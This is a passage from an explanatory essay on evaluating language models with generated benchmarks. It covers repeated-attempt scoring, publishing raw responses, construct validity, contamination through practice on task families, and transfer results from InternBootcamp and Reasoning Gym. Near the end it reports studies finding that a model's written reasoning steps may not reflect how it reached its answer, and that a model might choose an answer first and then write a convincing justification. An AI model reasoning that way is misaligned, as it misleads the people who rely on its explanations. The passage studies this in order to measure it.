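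Mean accuracy is the sensible default. Success in at least one attempt is relevant when the user can recognize a right answer, for instance with a proof checker. Success in every attempt is relevant when the model will do the same job repeatedly without supervision.

*Humanity's First Exam*, from Google DeepMind, measures the last of these. It has 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that need the same skill. People wrote the questions, so this is not a generated benchmark, but its families resemble small task families. Kelly and colleagues collected six answers to every question from each of 18 models. The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all 16 attempts right when it tries each of a family's four questions four times. Five models show the range:

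| Model | One attempt | All 4 attempts at a question | All 16 attempts in a family | At least one of the 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 99.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 98.8% |

Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points when scored on one attempt and by 29.4 points when all 16 attempts must succeed. The stricter score magnifies differences but is less precise, with Astra's margin of error growing from 1.5 to 4.3 points.

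If each of Astra's attempts had an independent 2.2% chance of failing, it would complete only 70% of families. It does much better because its failures are concentrated in the same few questions. Its score for answering a question correctly on all four attempts is almost the same as its score for a single attempt, so if it misses a question once, it usually misses it every time.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, since they solve nearly every family at least once. But one success in 16 attempts is weak evidence of ability, as Flash-Lite's 98.8% illustrates. By the paper's count, about half of the average shortfall on the strict score comes from questions that a model got wrong all six times, which looks more like inability than inconsistency. The scores also do not measure performance on everyday simple questions, because the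 team kept only questions that at least one trial model had failed.

Repeated attempts magnify verifier errors too. If a verifier independently rejects 1% of correct responses, a perfect model would pass all 16 attempts only 85% of the time. If it independently accepts 2% of wrong responses, a model that is always wrong would pass at least one of 16 attempts 28% of the time. Kelly and colleagues used a language model as the verifier, and a second model's audit found possible false rejections in about 0.3% of all responses. Refusals had a larger effect on Claude Opus 5.5, which refused 1.6% of the time, lowering its strict score from 67.4% to 63.0%.

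### The record to publish

Early in 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". ArgGYM's release is a good model for a generated benchmark:

| Part of the record | What ArgGYM provides |
|---|---|
| Case set | 1,440 frozen cases, each stored with the data its verifier needs |
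| Generator | the code, plus the random seeds that produced accepted cases and statistics on rejected ones |
| Prompts | a recorded version, the same for every model |
| Model settings | model names, reasoning levels and configuration files |
| Raw responses | absent from the paper's list of released material |
| Verifier | the scoring code and its version, with PyArg fixed at version 2.0.2 |

The most important missing files are the raw responses. Deveci and colleagues archived at least 21 runs, and their check with Arg2P depended on them. Without those files, outsiders can confirm that the verifier works on new responses but cannot confirm the published verdicts.

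The verifier's configuration must include the rule for awarding points. In one ArgGYM task, the model has to give the status of several claims at once. Qwen3.5-27B scored 88.7 out of 100 on it with partial credit, but got every claim right in only 35.8% of cases. Deveci and colleagues report both figures and use the stricter one as their main result.

If a team publishes a file with one row per response, listing the case, task family, attempt number and verdict, readers can calculate clustered standard errors and paired comparisons that the team did not report. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does these calculations from the output of common evaluation programs. The file should also list truncated responses, refusals and service errors, so readers can see what the denominator includes.

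If evaluators publish everything, the cases can end up in future training data. Kelly and colleagues released 112 of their 544 questions and kept the other 432 private, so outsiders cannot rescore or rerun the full exam. With a generated benchmark, evaluators can publish everything after the evaluation because they can generate new cases for the next evaluation.

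## What a score on generated cases says about reasoning

Suppose the task in a benchmark is to find the length of the shortest route across a grid with obstacles. A model that only adds the horizontal and vertical distances between the start and the destination will be right whenever the obstacles do not force a detour. If that is true of 70% of the grids, the model will score about 70%. It will score about the same on newly generated cases, and an independently written verifier will mark every answer the same way. The score is reproducible, but it is not evidence that the model can plan a route around obstacles.

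Psychologists call the missing property construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines it as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the ability in question. The 70% score is good evidence that the model gives the right length on 70% of grids from this generator. The broader claims that it can plan or reason need further support.

### How benchmarks justify their claims

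Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They started from 46,114 papers, filtered them with keywords and a language model, and had 29 experts assess those that remained. Reasoning was the subject of 18.5% of the benchmarks.

Most of the reviewed benchmark papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. The percentages are approximate, because most papers had one main reviewer, and agreement on the 46 papers that two people reviewed was only moderate. The sample also predates Reasoning Gym and InternBootcamp.

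The review recommends that benchmark designers define the ability, measure only that ability, choose representative problems, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity. A generator makes several of these recommendations easier to follow. The AIME contest does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Bean and colleagues warn that scores on such problems would not predict performance on larger numbers, but a generator can draw numbers of any size.

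Generating cases cannot define reasoning or justify treating a task as a test of it. For example, a random sample of Sudoku puzzles represents Sudoku very well, but adding more puzzles will not show whether Sudoku represents reasoning.

### Practice on a task family

A model can't have memorized the answers to fresh cases, but it may have trained on other cases from the same generator. This also applies to VeRA's fresh cases, because they keep the source problem's calculation.

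Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much such practice can help. They call a training problem a semantic duplicate if it shares the logical core of a test problem, so that learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. They fine-tuned Olmo 3, a small model with public training data, on rewritten versions of half the problems in each of three benchmarks. They then tested it on the original problems from both halves and on a related control benchmark:

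| Benchmark | Before | Practised half | Other half | Control, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, reasoning about short stories | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 28.3%, 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic, logic-grid puzzles | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
| MBPP, short Python programs | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

On MuSR, the model gained as much on the problems it had not practised as on those it had. Training on similar-looking text that did not contain duplicates barely changed the score. The control score stayed flat, which suggests that the improvement did not extend beyond MuSR, but this is weak evidence because the model was close to random guessing on the control throughout.

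Results differed on the other two benchmarks. Practice on paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped, and heavier rewriting lowered the score to about 28%. However, Olmo 3's earlier training data contained at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set, so the 36.9% may already include some benefit from practice. Practice for MBPP also raised the model's score on the control, a separate programming test, by almost 12 points, so it apparently taught the model something more general about programming. Evaluators have to measure how far practice carries over for each family.

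The effect also appears when duplicates make up only a small part of the training set. In a second experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with rewritten MuSR problems. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on the unpractised half than copies trained without those problems. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the copy trained without the problems got worse late in training.

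Developers' usual filters offer little protection because they mostly look for matching text. Spiesberger and colleagues tried seven methods on the duplicates they found in Olmo 3's training data, and none removed more than 6.5%. Cases from a public generator would be at least as hard to filter out, since every case has new numbers and often new wording.

### InternBootcamp's results inside and outside its benchmark

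Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on cases from all of InternBootcamp's task families and tested it on Bootcamp-Eval and nine outside benchmarks. They used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, separately and in sequence. For fine-tuning, they trained the model to imitate 55,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and 11,000 examples from mathematics datasets.

| Test | Original model | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning |
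|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootcamp-Eval | 24.4 | 46.9 | 61.1 | 59.5 |
| Average of nine outside benchmarks | 42.3 | 43.0 | 53.2 | 61.8 |
| KOR-Bench, logic and puzzles | 60.7 | 60.1 | 79.3 | 78.9 |
| AIME 2025, mathematics | 10.0 | 14.7 | 41.2 | 60.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, academic subjects | 69.1 | 68.3 | 76.1 | 77.1 |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 44.7 | 44.7 | 26.2 | 60.7 |

The effect of practice on generated cases is clearest in the model trained with reinforcement learning alone, because it was not trained on another model's solutions. It gained 22.5 points on Bootcamp-Eval and 0.7 on the outside benchmarks. Li and colleagues removed training cases that were identical to benchmark cases but kept others from the same families, so the model could train on the same kinds of puzzle it was tested on.

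Fine-tuning raised the average score on the outside benchmarks by 10.9 points, but the generated puzzles may not account for all of the gain. DeepSeek-R1 was a much stronger reasoning model, and imitating its solutions could have taught Qwen to reason at length whatever the subject. The mathematics examples probably helped on AIME. Two of the nine benchmarks, KOR-Bench and BBEH, were also less independent than the others, because Li and colleagues had built some of the training families from tasks in those two benchmarks. Fine-tuning raised their scores by 18.6 and 17.3 points, respectively.

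The fall to 26.2% on GPQA Diamond is odd because the same model improved on MMLU-Pro. The score is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, yet it rose to 60.7% after further training on puzzles, which is unlikely to have restored lost scientific knowledge. More likely, the fine-tuned model often failed to finish its answers or to write them in a readable form.

The last column gives the best evidence for a general improvement. Adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning lowered the Bootcamp-Eval score by 1.6 points but raised the outside average by 8.6, or by 5.4 without GPQA. A model that was only getting better at the benchmark's own puzzles would more likely show the opposite pattern. Reinforcement learning also helped DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which already reasoned at length, by 24.2 points on Bootcamp-Eval and 4.4 points on the outside average. Generated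 cases therefore seem to improve such models' reasoning beyond the benchmark, but by much less than their benchmark scores suggest.

Li and colleagues also trained a smaller model on 8, 32, 128 or 512 randomly chosen families and found that its Bootcamp-Eval score rose almost linearly with the number of families. They attribute this to the benefits of varied training. But some of the training families may also be in the benchmark, and if so, a random sample of 512 would contain about 64 times as many of these shared families as a sample of eight. Practice on those shared families alone could therefore produce a similar trend.

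Another result from the same experiments is harder to explain by practice alone. The model made no progress on three of the tasks when trained on each separately, but it began to improve on them after about 300 steps of training on the mixture of 512 tasks. Presumably, something it learned from the other tasks helped it find its first correct answers, which reinforcement learning could then build on.

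### Reasoning Gym's transfer experiments

Stojanovski and colleagues tested transfer more directly by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on some families and testing it on others. When the test family came from the same domain as the training families, accuracy rose by 11.7 points in algebra, 7.4 in algorithms, 6.3 in arithmetic, 3.3 in games and 2.0 in cognition. Each result comes from 50 problems in one held-out family, so one problem is worth 2 points. The rise in games, from 0% to 3.3%, is too small to support the paper's suggestion that training can create entirely new reasoning abilities.

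Some of the gains in other domains were much larger:

| Tested on | Before | After training on another domain |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% (algorithms), 45.6% (games) |
| Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% (algorithms), 6.8% (games) |
| Cognition | 11.6% | 24.9% (logic), 24.7% (games) |
| Graphs | 19.8% | 28.9% (logic), 22.5% (games) |
| Games | 8.4% | 9.2% (algebra), 7.6% (logic) |
| ARC, abstract grid puzzles | 6.5% | 4.2% (algebra), 4.3% (games) |

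Stojanovski and colleagues take these results as strong evidence of transferable reasoning, but some of the gains could come from learning the answer format. The model picked up the format early in training, which would have made more of its correct answers readable. This would help explain why training on games, where the model soon stopped improving, raised its algebra score by almost 22 points. Training a second copy of the model only to follow the format would show how much of the gain the format doesn't explain.

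They also trained two models on Reasoning Gym's algebra, arithmetic and geometry families and tested them on established benchmarks. Both Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B gained 0.5 points on GSM8K, well within the standard error of about 1.2. On MATH, Llama gained 1.1 points and Qwen 9.7. Because their training was so similar, the difference probably has more to do with the models than with the puzzles. Wu and colleagues found that a larger Qwen2.5 mathematics model had memorized many problems in MATH-500, which is drawn from MATH, so the training may have made it easier for Qwen to use what it had already learned.

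### General improvement or practice

Both explanations probably account for part of these gains, and testing on held-out families is the best way to measure how much each contributes. A researcher could train a model on half of Bootcamp-Eval's 118 families and test it on fresh cases from both halves. If accuracy rose by 30 points on the practised families and 25 on the others, most of the improvement would be general. If it rose by only 3 on the others, most of the improvement would come from practice on the trained families.

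Closely related families have to stay on the same side of the train-test split. Bootcamp-Eval has 31 cryptography families, so training on 15 and testing on the other 16 would mostly measure whether the model can transfer from one cipher to another. Holding out all 31 is a harder test. Transfer to a distant family is better evidence of general reasoning than transfer to a closely related one, but there is no sharp boundary between close and distant families.

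An evaluator rarely knows what a company trained its model on and cannot arrange such a split. The evaluator can instead write a new family after the model's release and keep the generator private until the test is over. Spiesberger and colleagues also recommend reporting a control benchmark from the same domain, one on which the model scores well above chance. If a new model improves on the public family but not on the control, practice on that family is a likely reason.

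A score can still be useful when the model has practised the task. Someone who needs a Sudoku solver has no reason to care whether the model practised on a million Sudokus. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge more broadly that developers may reasonably try to cover all common tasks in training instead of relying on generalization. A score on a practised task is a fair measure of performance on that task but a poor guide to tasks outside the training data.

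### Does procedural generation resist contamination?

How well a generator protects against contamination depends on what counts as contamination. It protects well against leaks of the evaluation cases themselves, and a clearly higher score on published cases than on private ones can reveal such a leak.

Equal scores on the public and private cases are harder to interpret, because the model may have learned nothing from the public cases or may have learned a method that works just as well on the private ones. If earlier models scored 50% on both sets and later ones score 80%, the published cases could have caused the whole increase without creating a gap. Something similar happened with MuSR, where the model scored 87.5% on the half it had practised and 87.9% on the other. Comparing public and private cases can therefore reveal memorized answers, but detecting practice on the family requires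 testing the model on a new family.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Even without practice, a model can reach correct answers by a bad method. Designers can guard against such shortcuts only if they think of them. If they suspect that a model ignores the obstacles in a grid, for example, they can have the generator produce more cases in which that shortcut fails. They can also ask for the route instead of its length, because a simulator will reject a route that runs through an obstacle.

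Other errors have no pattern. Suppose a model has to calculate 7 × 8 + 6 and writes "7 × 8 = 54" and then "54 + 6 = 62". The two mistakes cancel, so the final answer is right. A program that checks each line of arithmetic would catch both. Checking steps written in ordinary prose is harder and usually requires a language model, which also makes mistakes.

In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) used a classifier to flag contradictions between consecutive sentences of a model's reasoning, testing seven models on four benchmarks. The coherence scores had no statistically significant correlation with the accuracy of the final answers. With only 28 combinations of model and benchmark, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.37 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest relationship.

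The check is also narrow. It would probably pass "7 × 8 = 54" followed by "54 + 6 = 62", because the second line does not contradict the first. Şenol and colleagues cite earlier work in which this kind of check correlated only moderately with human judgments, at most 0.453. Their result therefore does not show that sound reasoning is unrelated to correct answers.

Better checks would find more errors but could not establish how the model arrived at its answer. Şenol and colleagues review several studies that found the written steps often do not reflect how the model produced the answer. A model might choose an answer first and then write a convincing justification. Changing one step and letting the model continue is more informative than checking the steps. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on that step. In a formal proof, the steps are the answer, so a proof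 checker can determine whether the argument is valid, but not how the model found it.

### What success on puzzles predicts

Puzzle scores are more useful if they predict how well a model will do other work. A rough calculation from Li and colleagues' results gives a correlation of about 0.67 between the Bootcamp-Eval score and the average on the outside benchmarks, across the two original models and the four trained versions. With only six models, a correlation below 0.81 is not statistically significant. The six are also variants of just two models, and the outside tests are benchmarks, not samples of real work.

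Şenol and colleagues found strong correlations between accuracy, consistency and robustness to rewording, but all three measure performance on the same questions. Their robustness measure covers only the questions a model first answered correctly, so some of its correlation with accuracy follows from the definition. Evidence about performance outside benchmarks is less common. Only 31.2% of the papers in Bean and colleagues' review compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

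A convincing study of whether puzzle scores predict performance on real work would test many separately developed models on both the puzzles and a sample of that work. It would check whether, among models of similar overall strength, those that do better on the puzzles also do better at the work. The comparison has to account for overall strength because stronger models tend to do better at almost everything. Training on the puzzles can weaken the relationship over time. Reinforcement learning nearly doubled Qwen's Bootcamp-Eval score but left its average on outside tests almost unchanged, so a prediction based on older models would have been far too optimistic.

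### Why narrow tasks are still useful

Realistic tasks have their own validity problem because they mix many skills. To arrange a company's meetings, for example, a model must read emails, work out who is available, search for a timetable that suits everyone and enter it in a calendar. If it fails, the result alone does not show which step went wrong. A generated timetable puzzle states the constraints plainly and tests only the search. A model that solves 95% of the puzzles but arranges only 40% of the real meetings probably has trouble with the emails or the calendar.

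Bean and colleagues recommend measuring only the intended ability, which supports this approach. They point out that even GSM8K combines reading, logic and arithmetic, and suggest accepting an expression as the answer so that the scoring program does the calculation. Stojanovski and colleagues value generators because they let researchers isolate a skill. In the timetable puzzle, an evaluator can increase the number of people from five to ten while keeping the wording and answer format the same, which is almost impossible with real emails.

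The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* showed that isolating a skill takes care, because Tower of Hanoi tests both planning and the ability to write hundreds of moves without a mistake. An imperfect measure can still be useful. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, and argues that they have driven progress anyway. A developer who wants to know whether a change to a model has improved its search may learn more from a timetable puzzle than from a thousand real calendars, as long as the developer has not trained the model on that puzzle.
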